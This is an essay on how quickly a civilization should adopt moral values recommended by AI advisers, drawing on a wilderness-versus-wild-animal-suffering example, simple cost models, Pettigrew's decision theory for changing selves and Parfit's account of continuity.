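# How fast a civilization advised by AI should revise its values

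## What it means for a civilization to change its values quickly or slowly

A civilization's values are the things its members care about for their own sake, such as liberty, kinship, beauty or the relief of suffering. Most societies once accepted slavery, for example, but nearly all now condemn it. The pace of such changes has depended on how fast people could think up arguments, persuade each other and bring up children who took the new view for granted. AI systems may soon work out moral arguments far faster than people can absorb them, and may recommend values that look better than the ones people hold. Whether a civilization should then still change its values slowly is a question for ethics, decision theory and, in part, economics, which has studied the drawbacks of fast and slow change in other settings.

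A *value revision* is a change in what a person or society cares about for its own sake. It differs from a change in factual belief, such as learning that fish feel pain, and from a change in policy, such as banning a kind of net, though either can accompany it.

### A civilization that loves its wilderness

Suppose a civilization leaves a third of its land wild. Nobody farms there, feeds the animals or treats their diseases, and people consider this restraint one of their best qualities. Families scatter the ashes of their dead at the edge of the reserves. The civilization has tested its AI advisers for decades on medicine, budgets and treaties, and has good reason to trust them. The government asks them to review the civilization's ethics, and a month later they present an argument.

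Far more creatures able to suffer live in the reserves than in the cities. Most of them die young, of hunger, cold, parasites or predators. People already accept that a stray dog's pain matters although nobody owns the dog, and the advisers can find no difference between the dog and a vole that would make the vole's pain count for nothing. They conclude that people should care far more about wild animals, and far less about wildness, than they do now. The best human philosophers look for a flaw in the argument and find none.

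The civilization is imaginary, but the argument resembles one that philosophers already make. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out that almost every sentient being is a wild animal, that most decisions give these animals no weight, and that most people have never thought about the matter. The essay raises the same worry about digital minds, which might one day run on computers in enormous numbers. The case would work as well with digital minds in place of voles.

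The advisers are recommending a value revision. They want people to care about voles for the voles' sake, and to stop treasuring something they now treasure. They have not discovered that voles feel more than biologists supposed, and they are not proposing a way to protect something people already value, as vaccinating foxes would protect pets. The set of values the advisers recommend is the *endpoint*.

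### Inquiry, adoption and irreversible commitment

How fast this civilization changes its values could refer to any of three things, each with its own speed. *Inquiry* is finding out which values would be better. In *adoption*, people and institutions come to hold the revised values and live by them. An *irreversible commitment* is an act, based on the revised values, that nobody can undo.

AI already speeds up inquiry. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype called Pensatura, which splits a philosophical question into tasks, develops arguments and objections, and keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on them. The goal is "philosophy on demand", fast enough to inform consequential decisions, though for now the system handles only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay says it uses about two billion tokens a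 day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. These figures measure volume, not quality. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) provides some evidence on quality. It ranked AI models by how closely their judgments of philosophical arguments matched the ratings of one person, Emery Cooper, and newer and larger models generally came closer. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research and the discipline to become capital-intensive. If that is right, a government that wanted answers sooner could buy more inquiry.

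Moral inquiry could also advance faster than other kinds of research. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog notes that philosophy is mostly a priori, so it doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments or clinical trials. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It is less certain that the answers would be right, since nobody can check most philosophical answers directly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

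Fast inquiry need not change anybody's values. The advisers in the wilderness case finish in a month, but the government may then archive their argument without acting on it. Bentham's Bulldog expects something close to this, guessing that most people would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a big deal. AI could also slow the adoption of new values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a population whose personal assistants follow each user's past preferences while social norms shift, and identifies value lock-in as one of the main risks. A small example would be an assistant that keeps planning families' holidays around their old love of untouched forest. The effect appeared in a simulation, and nobody has yet observed it in a real society.

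People can also adopt new values before anyone has examined them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments in an intended direction, and that the shift was still there 14 days later. The experiment measured ratings of vignettes over a short period, so it doesn't show that people changed how they live. Still, they took up the new judgments without anyone having to establish that they were better. In the wilderness case, a popular companion app could turn a city against the reserves in one summer, before anyone had read or checked the advisers' argument.

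A civilization can make an irreversible commitment without either of the other changes. A dozen officials at the land agency could read a summary of the argument and release a self-spreading genetic change that wipes out the owls. They could do this when the philosophers had barely started examining the argument and the public still loved its forests. Conversely, the whole population might accept the argument within a year and yet treat animal diseases one valley at a time, keep breeding stocks of every species and take only steps it could reverse.

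Commitments of this kind matter most when they fix the values themselves. *Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values is permanently fixed, with no way to correct it. *AGI and lock in* warns that very stable institutions could pose an existential risk if they implemented poorly chosen and inflexible values, but adds that humane values may need some kinds of stability to survive.

Much of the existing advice to go slowly is about irreversible steps. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed that humanity take a long time to work out its values before taking such steps, a period they called the "Long Reflection". In a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay on human unreadiness for powerful technology, Ord wrote that the delay applies to radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligent AI or a spread of humanity through the galaxy. He added that neither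 he nor MacAskill had ever suggested banning all new technology until the reflection ended. *For A Deep Reflection* likewise calls for careful thought before anyone settles the cosmos. This advice gives a civilization a reason to wait while it is still thinking. If AI compresses the thinking into a few years, the wait becomes short, and people still have to decide how fast to adopt its conclusions.

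### Why going slowly looks like a mistake

Suppose a civilization has finished checking its AI advisers' argument, accepts that the proposed values are better than its present ones, and could adopt them within a year. Some of its members propose to take forty years instead. During that time the voles would go on starving, and people who half-accept the argument would do less for them than if they accepted it fully. Each year of delay looks like a loss that the civilization chose. What reasons could there be for taking forty years?

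The puzzle assumes that the endpoint is in some sense better, and philosophers disagree about what that sense could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. For them, better values more closely fit the facts about what matters. If a vole's pain matters, it mattered throughout the centuries when the civilization ignored it, and the whole civilization can be wrong about it at once.

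Anti-realists reject facts of that independent sort, in ways that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sets out:

- Noncognitivists think that moral judgments do not aim at truth. A.J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.
- Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth and miss, much as an atheist thinks that claims about God do.
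- Non-objectivists accept moral facts but hold that they depend on us, as a diamond's price does and its being made of carbon does not.

Most of these people can still give "better" a meaning. The usual proposal is that better values are the ones people would hold if they knew more and thought more carefully, by their own standards of careful thinking. An error theorist will not call such values morally better but may still prefer to have them. *For A Deep Reflection* uses the example of someone who doubts that beauty is objective but still believes that making the universe beautiful takes careful thought. For cases where people would still disagree after this reflection, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a parliament of moral theories. If half of humanity would end up with one theory and the rest would split between two others, AIs should decide as though those theories held seats in the same proportions.

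Two commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubt that reflection leads people to what they truly value. One calls any process of reflection a mere proxy for a person's true values and expects slightly different versions of the same process to end in violent disagreement. The other replies that people have no true values for situations far from ordinary life and have to construct them as they go.

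The disagreement between realists and anti-realists affects how large the yearly loss is. A realist can say that the voles' suffering determines its size, whatever people think of voles. An anti-realist has to say whose standards measure the loss, because people who still love wildness will regard its passing as a loss, while those who have reached the endpoint will regard it as close to nothing. The puzzle is hardest to avoid when people judge the endpoint better by the standards they have now, as the wilderness case assumes they do.

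### How long should a change take?

A toy model helps show what an answer would have to look like. Its numbers are illustrative and not based on data.

Suppose a civilization decides to make a change of size *D* to its values and spreads it evenly over *T* years. At the start, the gap between its present values and the endpoint causes a loss of *w* per year. This loss falls steadily to zero as the gap closes, so it averages *w*/2 per year, and the total loss from waiting is *wT*/2.

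Change is also disruptive. Courts, schools and families have to learn new habits, and they cope better when less changes each year. Suppose the disruption in any year rises with the square of the speed. The speed is *D*/*T*, so the disruption each year is *a*(*D*/*T*)², where *a* measures how badly the civilization handles disruption. Over *T* years, the total is *aD*²/*T*. Going twice as fast makes each year four times as disruptive and halves the number of years, so the total disruption doubles.

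The cost of the whole change is therefore

*C*(*T*) = *wT*/2 + *aD*²/*T*.

A longer *T* raises the left-hand term and lowers the right-hand one. The total is smallest where a little extra time adds as much waiting as it saves in disruption, that is, where *w*/2 = *aD*²/*T*². Solving for *T* gives the best duration:

*T\** = *D*√(2*a*/*w*).

With *D* = 1, *a* = 100 and *w* = 2, the best duration is 10 years. If the stakes are four times as high, with *w* = 8, it is 5 years.

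| Duration in years | Waiting (*w* = 2) | Disruption | Total (*w* = 2) | Total (*w* = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 85 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 202 |

So a civilization can be certain that the endpoint is better and still do best by taking a decade to get there. This resolves the simplest form of the puzzle, since each year short of the endpoint is a real loss but hurrying causes losses too. But the model supports gradualism less than it may seem to, because the best duration shrinks toward zero as the stakes rise. With *w* at 20,000, the civilization should complete the change in about five weeks, and anyone who believes that the reserves contain vast suffering will want to set *w* high.

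The result also depends entirely on the assumption about disruption. Suppose that the change causes a fixed amount of disruption, *K*, however long it takes. The total loss is then *wT*/2 + *K*, which grows with every extra year. The civilization should change at once, or not at all if *K* is larger than everything it stands to gain. Say that *w* is 2, *K* is 150, and the civilization is planning for a hundred years. It loses 200 if it never changes and 150 if it changes at once. If it spreads the change over fifty years, it loses 150 from disruption and 50 from waiting, so it does no better than if it had never changed. If the disruption depends on how far the civilization moves, it may do best to go only part of the way, perhaps by treating sick animals while still treasuring the landscape, but it should still make that smaller change immediately.

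*Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs* (Hamermesh, 1988) used monthly records from individual plants and found that employment stayed the same when demand changed a little, and jumped straight to its new level when demand changed a lot. Earlier studies had found smooth adjustment because they added together many plants that had met different shocks. Moral change could work the same way. A society may take sixty years to turn against a practice because each person turns quickly but at a different time. So the fact that a society changed slowly is weak evidence that slow change was good for anyone.

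### Threshold reasons and speed reasons

We can use the two versions of the model to test any argument that a civilization should change its values slowly. The test is whether the harm described in the argument would shrink if the same change took five times as long. If it would, the argument gives a *speed reason*, a reason to make the same change more slowly. If the harm would stay the same, the argument gives a *threshold reason*, a reason to demand more before changing at all, whatever the speed.

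Suppose AI advisers propose that a civilization stop treasuring wildness. People who love its nature reserves will grieve. If they would grieve as much over a loss in forty years as over one next spring, their grief is a threshold reason. It raises the benefit needed to justify the change, and may rule the change out, but it is no reason to make the change slowly. The harm to the reserves' wardens is a speed reason, because it shrinks as the change slows down. If ten thousand wardens lose their jobs in one year, most will have nowhere to go, whereas over thirty years nearly all of them would retire anyway. People who are torn between yes and no often settle on "yes, but slowly" as a compromise. When the reasons against a change are all threshold reasons, that compromise does all the harm of the change and delays the benefit.

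Even a genuine reason to change slowly may not justify a government in holding everyone back. Economists faced this problem when they asked how fast a country should remove its tariffs. According to *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, the cost of moving workers and capital out of protected industries is not in itself a reason to lower the tariff gradually. People who face the right prices and bear the costs of moving will adjust at a sensible pace if nothing else distorts their decisions. Some distortions justify lowering the tariff gradually, and others justify measures to speed up the adjustment.

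The civilization could publish its AI advisers' argument immediately and let each household decide when to change its values. Anyone who wanted to slow people down deliberately would have to identify a harm to others, such as a village school closing for every child because many families left in the same year. If households are holding back only because each is waiting for its neighbours to change first, the government has a reason to speed up the change.

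Doubt about the advisers' argument is harder to classify. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the argument contains an unnoticed mistake. If the chance would still be one in five after ten years of gradual change, the doubt lowers the expected gain and is a threshold reason. If ten years of caring for the animals in a single valley would probably reveal the mistake, the doubt is a speed reason, and its strength depends on how much people can learn from the valley.

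## Choosing when the choice will change what you value

Even if the advisers' argument about wild animals contains no mistake, the people deciding whether to adopt its conclusion face a difficulty. They would normally decide by consulting what they care about, but this decision will change what they care about. They love wildness now and would see the change as the loss of something precious, but afterwards they would see almost no loss. Philosophers have studied this difficulty mainly in individual decisions, such as having children, emigrating or choosing a career.

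### Why the standard theory leaves the question open

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy. A person lists the ways the world might turn out under each option and gives each outcome a number, its *utility*, for how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the probability she assigns to that outcome, adds up the results, and picks an option with the highest total. In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

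*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* given *a*) × *U*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum covers every possible state of the world *s*.

The formula has only one *U*, but a person whose values will change has at least two. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew valued time with friends more than being a parent, but had seen some friends reverse that order once their first child arrived. The present *U* counts against adopting, the likely future *U* counts in favour, and the theory does not determine which to use.

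Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "Big Decisions" (2006) gave that name to choices that transform the chooser's future self and cannot be revoked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she thought these decisions fall outside the reach of rationality because the chooser becomes a different person. Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves", published the same year, described someone considering marriage who knows she will come to prefer whichever option she rejects.

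L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) distinguished two ways a big experience can transform people. It is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally* transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul's best-known argument concerns the first kind, and Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out its steps. Part of an outcome's value to a person lies in what it is like to live through it. She can assess that part only by imagining herself there, and she cannot imagine a kind of experience she has never had, so she has no number to put into the formula.

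Many philosophers reply that she can ask people who have had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everybody who looks into a mystery box enjoys what they see, but nobody can describe it. Looking into the box seems rational. Villiger also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

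This part of Paul's problem could give a civilization a reason to revise its values gradually. If a few towns gave up their love of wildness first, the others could hear from them before deciding. The others would need to treat those reports with care, though. Sarah Moss has argued that people gain knowledge from testimony about such experiences only if they can rule out being exceptions to it, and the first towns to volunteer would probably be those that already cared least about wilderness.

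Even if people learned from the towns' reports exactly what the new values were like to live with, they could still not know whether to judge them by the old standard or the new one. Some decision theorists see no puzzle here, because the standard theory tells a person to use the preferences she has now. Pettigrew replies that this makes the current self a tyrant. She could give up her present values only if doing so served them, and people who once held bad values would have had no reason to welcome better ones.

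Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, also denies that Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's cases threaten ordinary thinking about rational choice, and is more interested in how making a choice can itself transform a person. A surgeon who gives up a rich practice to volunteer in a war zone may create new reasons for herself by committing to the work. A civilization might commit itself to wild animals in the same way. But Chang accepts that this power has limits, since nobody can make jumping off a cliff worthwhile by choosing to jump. Chang's account also does not cover how long a commitment should take.

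### Looking for a standard that stays fixed

One way out is to find a deeper preference that never changes. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety. She has wanted physical pleasure all along, and only her body has changed. It is much harder to say what a new parent wanted all along. If it was to get whatever she prefers at the time, she should accept any change that leaves her better satisfied, however far it takes her from what she cares about now. A civilization that reasoned this way would have grounds to replace its love of forests with a love of car parks, because car parks are easier to supply.

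People also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may enjoy reality television but wish she enjoyed Handel. Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to choosing by these higher-order preferences. The idea suits the wilderness civilization quite well, since many of its members would still be drawn to the forests while wishing they cared more about voles. Pettigrew objects that higher-order preferences often change along with the others. New parents, for example, are also glad to have a parent's preferences, so we would still have to choose which set of higher-order preferences to use. He also finds it unclear why the higher-order preference should take priority, since the television viewer could resolve her conflict either by learning to like Handel or by deciding that her wish was snobbery.

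A third proposal is that there is one true utility function, and that each person's values are her best estimate of it. Changing one's values then means changing one's mind about a fact, so Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, a rule about beliefs, becomes relevant. It requires people's present confidence to match the confidence they expect to have later. If you are certain that tomorrow you will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, you should be 70 per cent confident now. By the same reasoning, a civilization that knew sound inquiry would convince it about voles should be convinced already, and a forty-year conversion would make no sense.

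The principle has exceptions. A person who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will feel sure she is floating in outer space, but this gives her no reason to believe it now. She should defer to her later self only if that self will be better informed. Pettigrew's main objection is that the proposal needs an objective fact about how much better self-direction is than conformity, or particle physics than playing in a band, and few people who believe in some objective values believe in that many. A moral realist could agree, because it may be a fact that a vole's pain matters even if there is no exact number of untouched hectares it is worth.

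### A weighted average over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own answer treats a person as a series of selves with different values. The present self makes the decision, but makes it on behalf of all of them, rather as a chief executive decides for a company. To score a possible life, the present self takes the utility that each self living that life would give it, multiplies it by a weight for that self, and adds up the results:

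*U\**(*s*) = *α*₁*U*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*s*).

Here *s* is a complete history, which includes the values the person will have at each time. The weights *α* lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The value of an act is then

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* given *a*) × *U\**(*s*).

The probabilities *P* belong to the present self alone. Pettigrew defends treating probabilities differently from values by imagining what the other selves could complain about. All the selves want true beliefs, so the others have no grievance if the present self considers their opinions and then uses its own best estimate. Their values have no such shared aim, and a self whose values got no weight could fairly complain that the decision ignored it.

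Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and police work leaves little room for self-direction. But she has read research suggesting that police training makes recruits value conformity more. Her past and present selves give a life in the police a utility of 2, while her future self as a police officer would give it 18. All her selves give conservation a utility of 6.

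Let *α* be the weight of the future police officer, so that the past and present selves share the remaining 1 − *α*. Then

*V*(police) = 2(1 − *α*) + 18*α* = 2 + 16*α*.

Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights, because all of Aneri's selves give it the same score. She should join the police only if 2 + 16*α* is more than 6, that is, if *α* is more than (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 1/4. If *α* is one fifth, the police score 5.2 and she should go into conservation, but if it is one third, they score about 7.3 and she should join.

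Pettigrew acknowledges a technical weakness in the rule. Its verdict can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In one example, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When the description also distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted child, adopting scores 0, although nothing about the child or the parent has changed. To solve this, Pettigrew holds that one level of description is the right one for making decisions. Anyone applying the rule to a whole civilization would have to specify that level.

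### Adapting to whatever surrounds you

If Aneri gives her three selves equal weight, which looks fair, she should join the police because the job would turn her into someone who likes it. Pettigrew calls the general problem the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman lives in an oppressive society, and she and her past self value life there at 2. She could campaign for reforms, and all her selves would value the improved society at 4. Or she could immerse herself in the official culture until she approved of the oppression. Under equal weights, she should do this if her later self would value life there at more than 8, because (2 + 2 + 8)/3 = 4, which is the average for reform.

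She could give no weight to a self with monstrous values. But there are milder cases, such as the person we accuse of selling out because they traded demanding ideals for comfortable ones. Pettigrew therefore proposes that, other things being equal, a self should get more weight the closer its values are to the present self's, counting only values relevant to the decision. The proposal draws on Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who disowns in advance the conservative he expects to become.

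Weighting by closeness can also stop a future self from determining the choice just because it values an option intensely. If Aneri's police self valued the job at 402 instead of 18, a weight of just over 1/100 would be enough to make her join the police. But if that self's values are also very distant from her current ones, its weight may be even smaller. This protection works only if the weight falls about as fast as the intensity grows, which the rule doesn't guarantee.

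A more serious problem is that weighting by closeness ignores whether later values are better or worse. In a 2022 *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Susanne Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that by retirement she will prefer to donate it. If she must commit today, weighting by closeness favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Similarly, a slave-owning society that weighted future generations by closeness would have given less weight to the abolitionists among its descendants. Anyone who corrects for this by giving better values more weight must first decide which values are better, and that judgement will largely determine the result.

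### Why later approval proves little

We cannot skip the weights and ask only whether people will be glad afterwards. Elizabeth Harman showed why with an example. In Pettigrew's version, a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad of her choice, since waiting would have produced a different child, but nobody would think this a good reason to conceive now.

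Approval before and after the choice is not enough either. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes two people deciding whether to adopt a child. The table gives the numbers, with the present self weighted at three quarters and the future parent at one quarter.

| | Parenthood, valued before | Parenthood, valued by the parent | Weighted score of parenthood | Score of staying child-free |
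|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

The Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but adopting lowers the value she gives her life as a whole. She still prefers parenthood afterwards because the value she gives the child-free life has fallen to 8. If we ask whether she is glad she adopted, we compare the life she has with the one she gave up, using only her new values. Pettigrew's rule instead compares how much she would value each life if she were living it.

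Governments face the same problem when they use nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would judge themselves better off as a result. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a nudge can create the very approval that would make it acceptable. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. By the time she learns of this, she loves the child so much that she is glad the government did it.

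AI advisers could do this on a much larger scale, since even short chatbot conversations can shift moral judgements. Pettigrew's revised test would use the weighted scores from before and after the nudge, but powerful persuaders might pass that too. The Happy Parent's future self values parenthood so highly that giving those future values a weight of just over 1/30 makes adopting come out ahead. If advisers could make people ecstatic about their new values, those people would likewise only have to give their future values a very small weight for conversion to come out ahead.

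People's approval after a change is evidence that the change was good only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose 95 per cent of a population would be glad after a change, whether it was for the better or for the worse. Then we cannot tell from their gladness which kind of change it was, even forty years later.

### Why good reflection may give reasons now

Bentham's Bulldog argues, on the other side, that you already have a reason to bring something about if you know that a wiser, more reflective version of you would be motivated to do so. On many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is whatever we would want after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if nothing is objectively valuable, reflective AIs would produce an improved version of human values instead of some alien truth.

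This differs from predicting that you will be glad. Deborah would be glad because of a bond that she would form with almost any child. A person who accepts the argument about voles after careful reflection does so because it withstood her objections, and she would have rejected a worse argument. Her approval therefore distinguishes good changes from bad ones, which ordinary later approval does not do.

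Pettigrew questions whether reflection can improve values that are already coherent, and asks whether we would judge the improvement by the old values or the new ones. The wilderness case provides a partial answer. People already believed that a stray dog's pain matters and that similar cases deserve similar treatment, so their old standards support the new conclusion. In other cases, the old standards may not settle the question. Reading an argument also may not be enough to show people what they would want. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel's remark that people can be vividly aware of a fact and still "dead to the import" that an experience later reveals in it.

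If Bentham's Bulldog is right, a citizen who knows where good reflection would lead her has a reason to help voles today, even if she still loves the untouched forest and expects to love it for years. She could pay for a trial of animal vaccines without feeling any differently about the landscape. The argument therefore doesn't support a delay in acting. It does allow her feelings to change slowly, because a wiser version of herself would consider how hard the change would be for someone like her when giving advice.

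### From one person to a civilization

Pettigrew arrived at the rule by comparing a present self choosing for its other selves to a state choosing for citizens with different values. Applying the rule to a civilization therefore returns to the group case, but some of the reasons the rule was plausible for Aneri don't apply there.

For a civilization, the selves would most naturally be successive generations, or the whole population at successive dates. Nations sometimes go through something like a personal transformation. The political scientist Peter Allen, writing for a London School of Economics blog, applies Eric Schliesser's phrase "collective transformative experience" to Brexit. Voters had little idea what leaving the European Union would be like until the process began, and the country's identity changed in ways that had been unclear beforehand. But people alive at the same date disagree,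 so somebody has to weigh the values of citizens within each generation before weighing the generations against each other.

Paul has objected that Pettigrew's rule treats our future selves like third parties, when the choice is difficult because they are us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also doubts that we can compare utilities across selves, since studies of how disabled people judge their own welfare suggest that such comparisons are hard. The first objection is weaker for a civilization, because its later generations are other people. The second is stronger, because there is no common scale for comparing a 6 that the people of 2030 give their way of life with an 18 that the people of 2070 give theirs.

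Weighting by closeness is also harder to defend when the selves are different people. Aneri may care less about a future self she hardly recognizes. But a government that gave citizens less weight the more they disagreed with it would be acting unjustly, and it is not clear why a generation may give its grandchildren less weight for the same reason.

In a person's life the present self sets the weights. Pettigrew thinks it should give every self some weight unless that self's values are abhorrent, and that it may owe more to past selves whose sacrifices it benefits from and to future selves whom the decision will affect most. These obligations conflict in the wilderness case. Earlier generations gave up farmland to create the reserves, which favours keeping them wild, but later generations would live with the new values for longest, which favours the change. The living would have to set the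 weights, or let their government or AI advisers set them. Aneri's answer changes when one weight passes 1/4, so whoever set the weights would in effect be choosing the outcome.

Burri makes a similar complaint about the theory in general. Its strictly rational part requires only that the weights sum to one, so it allows either option in most hard cases. Burri sees the theory mainly as a check on decisions people have reached in some other way, and adds that no work in decision theory is likely to do much better.

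Another gap in the rule is that it scores a history only by how much the civilization's own members value it. Pettigrew's discussion of parenthood is similarly limited to whether having a child would be good for the parent, not for the child. In the wilderness case, a vole's suffering counts only so far as some generation cares about it. A moral realist would say that this leaves out most of what is at stake.

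### Comparing a fast route with a slow one

Aneri chooses between two careers, not between a fast and a slow way of becoming a police officer. But the rule can compare different ways of reaching the same outcome as well as different outcomes, because it scores complete histories, including the values people have along the way.

The following invented numbers extend Aneri's to a civilization at three dates, twenty years apart. If the civilization keeps its values, its people give their way of life a utility of 6 at every date. If it sets out to change, its present people give the new way of life 2, people halfway to the new values give it 10, and people who have changed completely give it 18. On the fast route, the change is complete by the second date, so the utilities are 2, 18 and 18. On the slow route, the change is halfway complete by then, so they are 2, 10 and 18.

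With equal weights, the fast route scores highest. Suppose instead that people get more weight the closer their values are to present ones, so that people who are halfway through the change get 0.8 of the weight of present people and people who have changed completely get 0.1. Once these weights are scaled to sum to one, the slow route scores slightly higher than no change, and the fast route scores lower than no change. The last row of the table keeps these weights but follows the civilization for nine dates instead of three.

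| Weights and period covered | No change | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, three dates | 6 | 12.7 | 10 |
| Closer values count more, three dates | 6 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Closer values count more, nine dates | 6 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

So the theory can favour going slowly. In the middle row it does so because the halfway generation resembles present people enough to get nearly full weight, and already likes the new way of life. That is a weak basis for a forty-year plan, because it depends on weights that nobody can measure and the ranking reverses when someone looks further ahead. The "no change" column is also unrealistic for a civilization. Bentham's Bulldog points out that values are likely to shift a lot over long periods whatever anyone decides.

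A civilization that plans to change its values slowly also has to consider whether later generations will keep to the plan. Pettigrew describes someone who wants five minutes on social media and knows that, once logged on, she will want thirty. On one standard view, called sophisticated choice, she should predict this and compare thirty minutes with none, because five is not available. Likewise, a civilization that means to go only halfway should ask whether the generation that gets there will want to stop. It could try to bind that generation with a constitutional rule, much as the social media user could install an app that logs her off. But unlike the app, which restricts only the person who chose it, the rule would restrict people who never agreed to the plan.

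The rule can also take into account a reason to go faster or slower that comes from outside it. Suppose a fast change would throw courts, schools and families into such disorder that people at the second date would value their lives at 9 instead of 18. Even with equal weights, the fast route would then score 9.7 and the slow route 10. The difference would come from the disorder, and people would have to establish how bad it would be before applying the formula. Without a reason of this kind, a civilization can use Pettigrew's rule to judge whether a change is worth making by the weights it has chosen, but the rule gives no general reason to make a worthwhile change slowly.

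## Whether a civilization stays the same through many small changes

If the people who love their nature reserves became indifferent to forests overnight and cared about voles instead, we might say a different civilization had replaced theirs. If the same change took a century, we would probably say their civilization had matured. Slow change seems to let a civilization remain itself, which could be a reason to go slowly that Pettigrew's weighted average does not capture.

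### Connectedness and continuity

Derek Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares a person's life to the history of a nation. A nation survives if certain things continue, such as a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these in England, so it may be unclear whether England remained the same nation. But once historians know exactly what lasted, they have no further fact to discover about whether England survived. Parfit thinks most people accept this about nations but resist it about themselves. They assume that any future person must be either them or somebody else. Parfit argues that a person's survival also consists of links that can be stronger or weaker.

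He distinguishes two relations between the parts of a life. *Connectedness* is a matter of degree and consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having the same character trait. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. A woman may remember nothing of a day in her childhood, but if on every day since she has remembered the day before, a chain of memory leads back to it.

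The terms "connected" and "continuous" can also describe a civilization. Its people today are connected to those of a century ago to the extent that they share their predecessors' values, remember what happened to them and carry on their projects. The two populations are continuous if the population in each year is strongly connected to that of the next.

A society can have a lot of continuity from year to year and little in common with its distant past, or the reverse. Suppose one society replaces 1 per cent of its commitments every year, picking them at random from those it then holds. After a century it still has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its original commitments. A second society replaces 60 per cent overnight and then changes nothing for a hundred years, so it still has 40 per cent, slightly more than the first. But if continuity requires at least half of a society's commitments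 to carry over from each year to the next, only the first society was continuous throughout.

### What the slow path preserves

The slow society has preserved its values no better, but they change little from one year to the next. In any given year, nearly everyone understands last year's laws, and parents can follow most of what their children are arguing about. These are real benefits, but largely the same ones a society gains by avoiding disruption to its courts, schools and families. Does continuity matter beyond these benefits?

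If two societies each replace 60 per cent of their commitments, one overnight and the other over a century, both keep 40 per cent. The loss of connectedness is therefore a threshold reason, which counts against making so large a change but not against making it quickly. Continuity does depend on speed, but preserving it may take very little time. If continuity requires at least half of the commitments to carry over each year, a society can make the change in two years by keeping 63 per cent each year, which leaves about 40 per cent. A stricter standard would require more time.

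| Share of commitments that must carry over each year | Shortest time for replacing 60 per cent |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 years |
| 90 per cent | 9 years |
| 95 per cent | 18 years |
| 99 per cent | 92 years |

Someone who wanted the change to take forty years would have to require nearly 98 per cent of commitments to carry over from each year to the next, and the idea of continuity gives no reason to choose that number. Measuring from year to year is also arbitrary. If half of the commitments had to carry over from one day to the next instead, the society could replace them all in two days.

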